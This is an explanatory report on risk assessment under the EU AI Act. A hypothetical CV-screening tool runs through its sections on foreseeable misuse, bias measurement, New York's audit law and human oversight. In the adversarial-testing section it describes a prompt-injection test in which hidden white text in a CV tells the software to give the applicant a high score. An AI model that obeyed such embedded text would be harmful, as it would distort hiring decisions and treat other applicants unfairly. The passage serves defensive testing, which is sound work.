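Even on the broad reading, Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce. Schuett, in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), wrote about the 2021 proposal that excluding unforeseeable misuse makes providers responsible only for risks they can control. But providers can foresee some misuse that they can't prevent, such as a manager copying the scores into a spreadsheet and using them for something else. Article 9(3) limits the duty only slightly in such cases, because the provider can easily add a clear warning, which may stop some managers.

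Recital 65 encourages providers to consider giving a system additional training specifically to address foreseeable misuse, but they should not have to do so. The CV company would not have to teach its model to judge existing staff fairly. It could instead make the tool rank people only against an open vacancy, or block uploads from the employer's staff records.

### Searching for misuse

An assessor can begin by listing the people who will come into contact with the system and what each wants. Schuett recommends identifying potential users, intended uses and foreseeable misuses at the start of the risk management process. For the CV tool, the list would include recruiters under pressure to fill posts quickly, hiring managers who have a favourite candidate, and a personnel director who has to cut jobs. It would also include the IT staff who connect the tool to other software, and applicants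 who want a high score. The assessor then asks what each person could gain by departing from the instructions, and what would stop them.

Next, the assessor goes through the system's functions and asks who else might want each one's output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of an AI hiring tool. The software extracts facts from CVs, converts CVs and job descriptions into numbers it can compare, scores how well they match, and produces a shortlist from which a person chooses.

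Each stage suggests different misuses. The extracted facts form a database of people's careers, which a manager could search for former union officials. An employer could use the comparison to hire applicants who resemble current staff, and the scores to set starting salaries. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a checklist for providers of hiring tools, who are asked to list foreseeable misuse scenarios. They leave an empirical evaluation of the checklist to future work.

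The assessor should write each scenario in enough detail for someone to act on it. A designer can't work out what to change from "The tool could be used unfairly." A more useful entry would be, "A personnel manager planning redundancies uploads staff CVs, ranks them against a job description and dismisses the lowest-ranked employees." It identifies the user, the motive, the function and the people harmed, and it points to a possible control on uploads.

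### Learning from incidents

Records of past incidents can reveal misuses that the assessor would not have thought of. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm involving AI. For the CV tool, the assessor should look up hiring software and other software that ranks people, such as tools for university admissions or welfare claims, because the same misuse may occur in several fields.

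*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers write about with recorded incidents. The researchers collected 461,181 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risk, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, mostly because the developer had left the standard template unchanged. The researchers used a language model to extract and classify the risks in the rest, then compared those risks with 967 from academic and industry frameworks and with 869 incidents.

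Malicious use accounted for 4% of the risks that developers mentioned, 17% of those in the frameworks and 22% of the incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Developers wrote mainly about bias and toxic content (44%) and technical failures (37%). Those problems together accounted for about half of the incidents, but a developer who lists risks from memory may well leave out deliberate misuse.

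These percentages don't show how many misuses a careful assessor would miss for one product. Many of the cards describe general models, whose developers may not know what other people will build with them. The incident figures are also incomplete, because newspapers are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a recruiter who stops reading CVs. Over-reliance on AI and loss of human control made up only 2% of incidents, but such incidents may be common and rarely reported.

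Assessors who use a ready-made list of risks need to check what it was designed to cover. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of ten leading risks in applications built on large language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared that list with a large collection of incidents and found that 2,394 of them, more than a third, fell outside its scope. These included cases of discriminatory hiring tools. The list covers technical weaknesses in language models, so the omission is not a mistake. But a CV-screening company that relied on the list alone would prepare for attacks by hackers and overlook misuse by its own customers.

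### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, people try to make a system do something harmful. One tester could log in to the CV tool as a hiring manager and try to rank current staff. Another could hide an instruction to the software in a CV, such as "give this applicant a high score", using white text that a human reader won't see. A third could look for a combination of filters that removes most older applicants. For each attempt, the testers record whether it worked, how long it took and what skill it required.

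Test results show whether a misuse is possible and how easy it is, but not how often customers will attempt it. Testers also tend to find the kinds of misuse they are looking for, so the company should include people with recruitment experience as well as security specialists. Parliament's amendments, published on EUR-Lex, would have required providers to set test thresholds suited to either the intended purpose or foreseeable misuse, but the final Article 9(8) mentions only the intended purpose. A provider could therefore meet its thresholds without testing any misuse.

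### Scenarios from language models

Language models can draft misuse scenarios in seconds. Rao and colleagues describe several tools that help developers think of risks. ExploreGen, for example, generates possible uses of a technology and classifies them by risk level under the AI Act, while FarSight shows developers news articles about related incidents as they build a prototype. An assessor can easily collect hundreds of suggestions with such tools and then has to decide which are relevant.

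*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name meant to automate part of that decision. The system takes a description of an AI use and a category of risk, such as unfair discrimination. It breaks the claim that the risk applies into smaller claims about parts of the use, then searches the web for evidence on each one. If the evidence supports more than half the smaller claims, the system treats the risk as relevant.

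The researchers tested LITMUS on 320 pairs of a use and a risk. For 200 pairs, they took cases from the AI Incident Database and had a language model rewrite each one as a description of a planned use, as if nothing had gone wrong yet. ChatGPT generated the other 120, in which the risk was not meant to apply. The researchers gave LITMUS each pair twice, once with the claim that the risk applied and once with the claim that it did not. They did the same with GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

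| Claim in the prompt | System | Real risks found (of 200) | False alarms (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk applies | LITMUS | 196 | 33 |
| The risk applies | GPT-OSS-120B | 199 | 32 |
| The risk does not apply | LITMUS | 177 | 11 |
| The risk does not apply | GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 55 |

The two systems performed almost equally well when the claim in the prompt was that the risk applied. When the claim was that the risk did not apply, GPT-OSS-120B still found every real risk but raised many more false alarms. LITMUS's overall score stayed the same, which supports Tirupathi and colleagues' conclusion that it is not sensitive to how the claim is worded, but its errors changed. It missed 4 real risks with the positive wording and 23 with the negative, so its recall (the share of real risks it found) fell from 98% to 89%, while its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) rose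 from 86% to 94%.

In a first list of misuses, missing a risk is worse than including a false alarm, because a reviewer can delete a false alarm in a minute but may never think of a risk that the software missed. An ordinary language model may therefore be good enough for drafting the list. LITMUS is more useful for checking it, because it links to the pages it found and shows evidence on both sides. When the researchers checked 75 of GPT-OSS-120B's citations, fewer than one in five were correct in every detail.

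Three experts also answered three questions about each of 50 LITMUS records. At least two experts agreed on 146 of the answers, and LITMUS matched 129 of those, or 88%. The experts agreed with one another only 72% of the time on average, so the majority view is an uncertain standard.

The test was easier than a real search for misuse. Each pair named the risk, so LITMUS only had to recognise it. ChatGPT had also generated the invented pairs to be unrelated, and all the real risks had already caused reported incidents. LITMUS treats a lack of evidence for a risk as evidence against it, so it is likely to reject a misuse that nobody has documented. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using LITMUS alongside experts who try to anticipate new hazards.

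Assessors can also misjudge documented risks. One test case involved the property company Zillow, which closed its home-buying division after its software predicted prices inaccurately. LITMUS found research showing that software can predict house prices accurately and concluded that the risk did not apply. An assessor could make the same mistake with the CV tool by treating studies of accurate hiring software as evidence that employers won't misuse it.

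None of these studies measured what share of one product's misuses a full search would find. Combining several methods is sensible because each misses different misuses, but nobody can calculate from this evidence how many would remain undiscovered.

### Misuses of the CV tool

The easiest misuse to predict is that recruiters will accept the scores without reading the applications. If each application takes two minutes to read, reading all 18,000 takes 600 hours a year, and the employer bought the tool to save most of that time. Recruiters who trust the ranking after a few good hires may stop checking it without deciding to break the rules.

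Using the ranking to decide dismissals is deliberate and probably rare, but it is foreseeable. The personnel staff who plan redundancies already have accounts, and the tool can read an employee's CV as easily as an applicant's. A numerical ranking also looks objective, which appeals to an employer that expects complaints. Old CVs don't show how well people have done their jobs since, so competent employees could be dismissed. The misuse's rarity lowers the probability in the risk estimate, but it still belongs on the list.

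Employers will also be tempted to use the tool for jobs the company never tested it on. If the company tested it on applications for office work, an employer that also hires delivery drivers has an obvious reason to use it for those applicants too. The tool might then rank drivers by the quality of their writing. The automatic rejection emails are also foreseeable if the company lets customers export scores to other software, because it should expect them to use that feature.

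A recruiter might filter out people with career gaps to avoid hiring mothers. This may be illegal, but illegal behaviour can still be predictable. If the tool has a filter for career gaps, the company that built it has made the discrimination easy and can remove the filter. If the recruiter prints the CVs and throws away the women's, the discrimination is just as serious, but it is not a misuse of the AI system.

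Hidden text in CVs is harder to classify. Applicants have a strong motive to try it and need only a word processor. But an applicant who sends a CV to an employer may not legally be a user of the tool. The company has to deal with the problem anyway, because the Act separately requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate their output.

Suppose a criminal steals a copy of the software, removes its access controls and rebuilds the part that extracts facts from CVs. The criminal then uses it to search a hacked archive of private letters for people to blackmail. The company could not reasonably be expected to foresee this use, which involved illegal access, technical skill and a purpose unrelated to hiring. It should, however, foresee that someone might try to steal applicants' data.

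The Act gives no probability at which misuse becomes foreseeable. A workable test is whether someone with ordinary access and an ordinary motive could misuse the system without rebuilding it. If so, the assessor should include the misuse, even if it is malicious. The assessor should also include misuse that fails this test if people have already misused similar products in that way. The test is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, which has no single intended purpose and a much wider range of users.

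Which misuses are foreseeable can also change after release. The company might find in its records that a customer has created a "vacancy" with 300 applicants, all of them current employees. The company would then know about the misuse, whether or not it had predicted it, and would have to evaluate it under Article 9(2)(c). Assessors should therefore date their lists and record why they left a misuse out. Without that record, nobody can later tell whether they considered the misuse and reasonably rejected it, or never thought of it.

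## How is bias measured, and how much is too much?

The CV tool could treat people unfairly even when recruiters use it as the company intends. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The article gives no formula for measuring bias and no numerical limit on how much is acceptable.

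### Biased data, biased outputs and discrimination

Data are biased when they misrepresent the people a system will judge. Suppose the company trained its tool on past hiring decisions in which managers had marked applicants down for career breaks. The training data then contain the managers' preference, and the tool will probably learn it.

A finished system's outputs are biased when it treats groups differently without good reason, for instance by scoring women lower than equally qualified men. Biased data often cause this, but developers can also cause it with balanced data, for example by choosing a scoring rule that rewards unbroken employment. Developers can sometimes correct for skewed data, so an assessor has to test the outputs as well as inspect the data.

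Whether an employer has discriminated is a legal question that group figures alone don't settle. In both the EU and the US, an employer can discriminate by treating someone worse because of their sex or race, or through a neutral-looking practice that puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. EU lawyers call the second kind indirect discrimination, and US lawyers call it disparate impact. A gap in shortlisting may be lawful if the job requires a welding certificate that more men than women hold. Rejecting a woman because she is a woman is unlawful even when the overall figures are equal.

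### Measuring the CV tool

The auditors' sample contained applications from 1,000 men and 800 women. The auditors read every CV and judged 400 of the men and 240 of the women to be qualified. The tool shortlisted 300 men, 240 of them qualified, and 176 women, 144 of them qualified.

| Measure | Formula | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Shortlisted applicants ÷ all applicants | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% | 176 ÷ 800 = 22% |
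| True positive rate | Qualified applicants on the shortlist ÷ all qualified applicants | 240 ÷ 400 = 60% | 144 ÷ 240 = 60% |
| False positive rate | Unqualified applicants on the shortlist ÷ all unqualified applicants | 60 ÷ 600 = 10% | 32 ÷ 560 = 5.7% |
| Precision | Qualified applicants on the shortlist ÷ everyone on the shortlist | 240 ÷ 300 = 80% | 144 ÷ 176 = 82% |

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate:

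impact ratio = 22% ÷ 30% = 0.73

A US guideline treats a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as evidence of a possible disparate impact. The tool's ratio is below that threshold. The tool would have to shortlist 16 more women to reach 0.8, and 64 more to match the men's selection rate.

The true positive rate, however, is 60% for both men and women, so a qualified woman is as likely to be shortlisted as a qualified man. The company could accurately advertise that its tool treats qualified men and women equally, and a critic could accurately reply that it selects women 27% less often.

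Neither of them would have noticed the false positive rates. An unqualified man is nearly twice as likely as an unqualified woman to get through. As a result, the employer wastes some interviews, and weaker male applicants get a chance that weaker female applicants don't.

### Why the measures conflict

The share of a group that is qualified is called its base rate. In the sample it is 40% for men and 30% for women. The selection rate depends on the base rate as well as on the tool's errors:

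selection rate = (base rate × true positive rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Suppose the company changed the tool so that women had the men's error rates. It would shortlist 60% of the 240 qualified women and 10% of the 560 unqualified ones, or 200 women in all, a selection rate of 25%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for 5 percentage points of the original 8-point gap, and the difference in false positive rates accounts for the other 3.

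This change would raise the impact ratio to 0.83, above the US guideline. But the auditors considered all 24 of the extra women unqualified, and precision for women would fall to 72%, compared with 80% for men.

The company could aim for equal precision instead. At 80% precision, the shortlist has one unqualified person for every four qualified ones. If the true positive rate stays at 60%, that means 60 unqualified men and 36 unqualified women. The 60 men are 10% of all unqualified men, but the 36 women are only 6.4% of all unqualified women, so the false positive rates differ again. The general relationship is:

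false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × true positive rate

Two groups with different base rates therefore can't have the same precision, true positive rate and false positive rate, unless the tool never shortlists an unqualified applicant or never shortlists a qualified one. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but the conflict remains as long as the tool makes errors of both kinds. Even a perfect tool would fail the US guideline on this sample. It would shortlist all 400 qualified men and all 240 qualified women, which is 40% of the men and 30% of the women, a ratio of 0.75.

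The choice of measure depends partly on how far the assessor trusts the judgement of who is "qualified". Selection rates don't use that judgement, so prejudice in it can't distort them, but the other measures all rely on it. If the auditors wrongly marked 40 women as unqualified because of career breaks, and the tool rejected all 40 for the same reason, the audit would report a true positive rate of 60% for women when the actual rate was 144 out of 280, or 51%.

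For this tool, the company should report both selection rates and error rates, and explain who decided which applicants were qualified. If it must target one measure, the true positive rate is reasonable because the most serious harm is that a qualified person loses the chance of a job. But this holds only as long as independent evidence supports the decisions about who was qualified. If the only evidence is the employer's own hiring history, selection rates are safer.

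### Could the gap be chance?

The auditors saw a tenth of the year's applications, and another tenth would have given slightly different figures. A standard test compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. For men and women, p is 476 ÷ 1,800, or 26.4%, and z is 0.08 ÷ 0.0209, or about 3.8. Statisticians conventionally treat a z above 1.96 as clear evidence of a difference. If the tool really selected men and women at the same rate, a gap this large would appear in fewer than 1 in 5,000 samples.

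A standard 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.62 to 0.86. The auditors can be confident that the tool selects women less often than men, but not that the ratio for the whole year is below the four-fifths guideline of 0.8.

The sample includes only 40 women over 55, and the tool shortlisted 9 of them (22.5%). The men's rate was 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.75, close to the figure for all women. But z is only about 1.0, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 21 percentage points in the men's favour to 6 in the women's.

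The sample was too small to reveal much bias against older women, so it would be a mistake to report that the auditors found none. With about 165 women over 55 and the same selection rates, the gap would be statistically significant by the conventional test. The full year's records should include about 400, so the company could settle the question by asking the employer for more data. It should decide beforehand which groups to compare, because an assessor who tests twenty groups can expect to find about one statistically significant gap by chance even if the tool is fair.

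### The four-fifths guideline in dispute

The four-fifths figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It has always been a rule of thumb. An employer whose ratio is below it can still defend the selection procedure as job-related and necessary for the business, and a ratio above it doesn't guarantee that the employer will win a case. EU equality law sets no fixed ratio.

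In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The guidelines could make employers liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent, which the Justice Department said pressured them to discriminate by race. The federal personnel office dropped its references to the guidelines from 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC was aiming for a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027.

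These steps don't repeal Title VII. Another article in the National Law Review pointed out that the EEOC has removed its guidance on AI hiring tools from its website, but the statute still prohibits disparate impact and covers AI like any other selection method. Experts interviewed in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) advised employers to keep analysing their results for adverse impact. This is sensible, since employees can sue without the federal government's help and a later administration could return to the old policy.

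### Language models and the missing error ranges

Researchers who test hiring software often omit the kind of uncertainty estimate that the CV tool's auditors calculated. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 fairness measures from a survey of research on algorithmic hiring. Risk science, the general study of how to assess and communicate risk, calls for an estimate of uncertainty as well as severity. By the paper's criteria, 20 of the 21 described only severity. Of 28 reported sets of results, 21 gave single figures with no indication of how much they might vary.

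The exception was a measure that estimates how well software can guess a person's sex or another sensitive trait from supposedly neutral data. It helps find proxies, such as a women's college on a CV, but doesn't measure how much they affect who gets a job.

Wilson and colleagues then reanalysed an experiment on language models that Wilson and Caliskan had published in 2024. The experiment used real CVs and job descriptions for nine occupations, with 80 names added to the CVs to suggest Black men, Black women, white men or white women. Three language models ranked equally qualified candidates who differed only in name. In the original results, the models significantly preferred CVs with white names in 85.1% of tests and those with Black names in 8.6%.

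When GritLM, one of the models, ranked white and Black men, the average impact ratio in the top 50 places was 0.763. The average was precise, with a 95% range of 0.759 to 0.768, but the ratios for individual job descriptions ran from 0.042 to 1.0. An employer that knew only the average would have little idea what ratio to expect for its next job advertisement.

The threshold mattered even more. With a threshold of 0.8, 55% of the screening scenarios counted as discriminatory. With a threshold of 0.666, which the researchers derived from a test of statistical significance, the share fell to 21% for the same model. They suggested reporting the probability of harm as a range, from about 20% to 57%, to show readers how much it depended on an unsettled choice.

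Chance probably explains part of the 55%. Suppose a tool picks 50 people at random from 50 white men and 50 equally qualified Black men. Even without bias, the impact ratio will fall below 0.8 about 32% of the time and average about 0.86. The ratio is unreliable for short lists, and random variation can only push it down from 1 because the formula always divides the lower selection rate by the higher one. An assessor should compare a tool's results with what a random draw would produce.

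The researchers also proposed a one-page "AI Risk Report Card" that gives the severity, the variability and the strength of the evidence in plain language. They rate GritLM as "very high risk" on their sample card, based on moderate harm and high uncertainty. A manager might read only that label and miss that the researchers considered the evidence weak, since the experiment simplified real recruitment and involved no human reviewers. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the card helps.

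Developers have since released much more capable models, so these percentages don't predict how a current one would rank CVs. The method still applies, and it is especially useful when a company builds its tool on another developer's language model, as in the hiring systems that Punzi and colleagues studied. The company is legally responsible for the finished tool but may be unable to inspect the model's training data. It can still change the names on CVs and compare the rankings.

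Rankings don't capture every kind of bias. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) looks for disparities in the everyday activities of AI agents, outside usual settings such as hiring. It also examines an assumption behind the four-fifths guideline, that the cases with the largest measured disparities are the ones people most want addressed.

### Testing requires sensitive data

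An experimenter can test a tool with made-up names, but a company that wants to know how its tool treats real applicants has to know which groups they belong to. EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The CV company can therefore compare men with women, or younger with older applicants, under the ordinary rules, but it needs special permission to test for bias against ethnic minorities or disabled people.

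The new Article 4a of the AI Act, in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, gives providers of high-risk systems that permission where the processing is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. It replaces a similar provision in Article 10 and sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The provider technically limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
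- The provider strictly controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality see the data.
- The provider doesn't transmit the data to other parties or let them have access.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

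The old provision covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also lets deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, process sensitive data under the same conditions. For this wider group, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article expressly doesn't oblige them to look for bias, so it allows the employer to test the CV tool for ethnic bias but doesn't require it.

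In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to the weaker test of necessity in the Commission's original proposal and asked legislators to keep the strict one. They also wanted the wider permission limited to cases where bias could have sufficiently serious effects. The final text restores "strictly necessary", but its list of relevant effects is broad enough to cover many systems. Their concern is understandable, because someone who wanted to discriminate could misuse a database of applicants' ethnicity and health that was collected to prevent discrimination.

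The ban on sharing is a practical problem because the employer is in contact with the applicants and could ask about their ethnicity, but only the company can retrain the tool. On a strict reading, the employer couldn't give the company the answers, and neither could give an outside auditor access to them. The employer could instead run the company's test itself and send back only the totals. But totals for small groups can identify people, so the employer might have to withhold the figures for the applicants about whom least is known.

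Once a company has corrected a bias and deleted the data, it can't use that data to check whether the bias returns after the next update. It would have to collect new data and justify doing so again. Applicants may also decline to answer, and those who fear discrimination have the most reason to, so even a large sample could be unrepresentative.

### The draft standard on bias

JTC 21, the committee behind the risk management draft, is also writing a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, to support the Act's rules on data. Work began in November 2024. The committee circulated a working draft in March 2026 and consulted on it for five weeks, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The European Trade Union Confederation responded by proposing more guidance on reducing bias. DIN's project page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists a draft dated November 2026.

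The draft covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from design choices such as the algorithm. It includes bias that the provider and deployer consider "unwanted" under their own specification of the system, in the context of the AI Act. This wording suggests that companies will have to decide much of what counts as too much bias, although they can't permit discrimination that the law prohibits. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of standards bodies under the Act, questions whether these bodies have the legitimacy to settle matters of fundamental rights. A standard could still improve on current practice without setting a ratio, for example by requiring providers to justify their measure of bias and report its uncertainty.

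### New York's compulsory audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since 5 July 2023. The city Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. The law bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Fines start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

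The city's rule requires the audit to be "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", as quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). The auditor must at least calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

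For the CV tool, the published summary would give men a ratio of 1.00 and women 0.73. The employer could keep using the tool because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, though discrimination law would still apply. The summary wouldn't have to include true positive rates, so readers couldn't tell whether qualified women had a fair chance. It also wouldn't have to cover women over 55, because Local Law 144 leaves out age.

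The rules also leave much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, including the recruiters who may correct or worsen the tool's bias. They also don't specify how the auditor should get access to the tool or interpret the evidence. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose audit firm built software for the required calculations, encountered related problems. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they write that the reliability of the data, the range of groups covered and the impact ratio itself need attention, among other things. Some auditors do more than the minimum. The framework for assurance audits, for example, adds a review of the company's governance and a risk assessment.

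Only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). This doesn't show how many employers broke the law, because nobody knows how many use the tools it covers. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and one with a poor impact ratio has an incentive to conclude that its recruiters make the decisions rather than its software. The published ratios are therefore probably better than those of hiring tools in general.

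In December 2025, New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's team found at least 17 possible violations when it reviewed the same companies.

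The department had received only two complaints in two years. Applicants often don't know that AI has screened them, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), so the low number is poor evidence that employers complied. Those who wanted to complain might also have had trouble doing so, since staff at the city's 311 helpline correctly routed only three of the 12 test calls that the comptroller's team made about the law, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

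The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department accepted most of them, including better routing of complaints, staff training and more proactive reviews. It has since toughened its enforcement in general under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Checking published audits more carefully will catch employers that miscalculate their ratios. To find those that published nothing, inspectors will have to ask employers what software they use.

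## How is human oversight planned, and how much risk does it remove?

If the CV tool rejects a qualified applicant, a recruiter can put them back on the shortlist, but only after looking at the application and recognising the mistake. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, which means people must be able to monitor the system, question its output, and override or stop it. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an article from Germany's electrical engineering association, calls oversight a mandatory risk control. An assessor therefore has to estimate how much harm it prevents, as with any other control.

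### Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to a degree that suits its risks, its autonomy and the setting. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output and to stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The CV company could do both, by showing recruiters the reasons for each rejection and by telling the employer to re-read some of the rejected CVs.

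VDE lists preventing automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, among the aims of Article 14. The Act itself requires only that overseers can remain aware of this tendency. It is stricter about some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

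Article 26 requires the employer, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the company's instructions, and suspend use if the tool presents a risk. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An employer could therefore appoint a well-trained recruiter with full authority to overrule the tool, but give them too many CVs to use that authority effectively.

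### The draft standard

JTC 21, the committee behind the risk management draft, is also writing a standard on human oversight. In its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, expected the oversight requirements to appear in prEN 18229-1, which then covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The version of prEN 18229-1 that went out for comment in May 2026 covers only logging, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Human oversight is now in a separate draft, prEN 18229-3.

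The logging draft supports oversight by requiring logs that help deployers monitor a system. If a harm can't be undone, the provider must ensure that the logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A rejected job applicant may not suspect a mistake for months, and by then the logs may be the only evidence of whether a recruiter opened the CV.

The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the oversight draft goes into more detail than Article 14. The draft has headings on how fast people must react, what to do when nobody could intervene in time, and how to handle overload. Another heading is "Testing for automation bias", which suggests that providers will have to do more than make overseers aware of it. The part on measures that the deployer carries out has a heading on limits to residual risk. These limits could restrict how much danger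 a provider may leave for deployers to catch, though the heading doesn't say what they are.

DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. The employer would therefore see most of it through the CV company's instructions.

### Before, during or after the decision

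Oversight can take place at several points. If a person has to approve each decision, the CV tool only makes suggestions, and a recruiter reads each CV before the applicant is rejected. The tool rejected 1,324 of the 1,800 applicants in the auditors' sample, or about 13,240 a year if the sample is typical. Reading those CVs would take 441 hours a year and use up most of the time the tool saves, so the employer is unlikely to allow this for long.

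The employer could instead let the tool decide while a person monitors it and intervenes when something looks wrong. A recruiter might receive an alert when the tool rejects everyone who applied for a post. This takes the recruiter much less time, but the alert has to arrive early enough to act on. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes how a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. Hiring is slower, so the employer can hold rejection emails for a few days.

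With review on appeal, a person looks at a decision only after somebody complains. This costs the least and gives the reviewer new information from the applicant, but most wrongly rejected applicants have no reason to think the tool made a mistake. If 1 in 50 wrongly rejected applicants appealed, even a perfect reviewer would correct only 2% of the wrongful rejections.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which people set a system's objectives and review its overall performance. This can reveal bias against groups, but it detects harm to individuals late. It would be sensible for the employer to check some of the rejections too.

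### Estimating the effect

The effect of a review depends on three quantities:

share of errors removed = share of cases reviewed × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors corrected

Suppose recruiters re-read a random 20% of the rejected CVs, notice half of the wrongful rejections among them, and correct every one they notice:

0.20 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.10

The review removes 10% of wrongful rejections. In the auditors' sample, the tool rejected 256 qualified applicants, which scales up to about 2,560 a year. Recruiters would re-read 2,648 CVs, about 512 of them from qualified people, and reverse the rejections of 256 of these.

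Because the quantities multiply, one low figure limits the whole result. Training that raised the share of errors noticed from 50% to 75% would increase the effect only from 10% to 15%. Reviewing 40% of the rejections instead would increase it to 20%, provided that the recruiters still noticed half the errors. If they rushed and noticed only a quarter, the effect would stay at 10%.

The formula assumes that the recruiters choose CVs at random. They could do better by reading those that scored just below the cut-off, where mistakes are probably most common. If that fifth of the rejections contained 40% of the wrongful ones, the same review would remove 20% of all wrongful rejections. But a tool that heavily penalises career breaks may give qualified people very low scores, and recruiters who read only borderline cases would never see them. The employer could divide its reviews between borderline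 cases and randomly chosen ones.

An average can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose recruiters notice 60% of the wrongful rejections among men but only a third of those among women. Overall they still notice half and rescue 256 people, but 192 of those are men. The tool shortlisted 60% of qualified applicants of either sex. The recruiters' review would raise that to 64.8% for men and 62.7% for women, introducing a gap between them.

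Reviewers also make new mistakes. If they wrongly reversed 5% of the correct rejections they read, about 107 unqualified people a year would join the shortlist. Such errors may be acceptable in hiring, where they usually lead to a wasted interview, but they would matter more in cancer screening, where a wrong reversal could lead to unnecessary surgery.

### Do people correct biased recommendations?

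People with automation bias also tend to discount information that contradicts the machine, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two types of resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, for example when a recruiter rejects a strong applicant because of a low score. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, for example when a recruiter never opens the rejected CVs.

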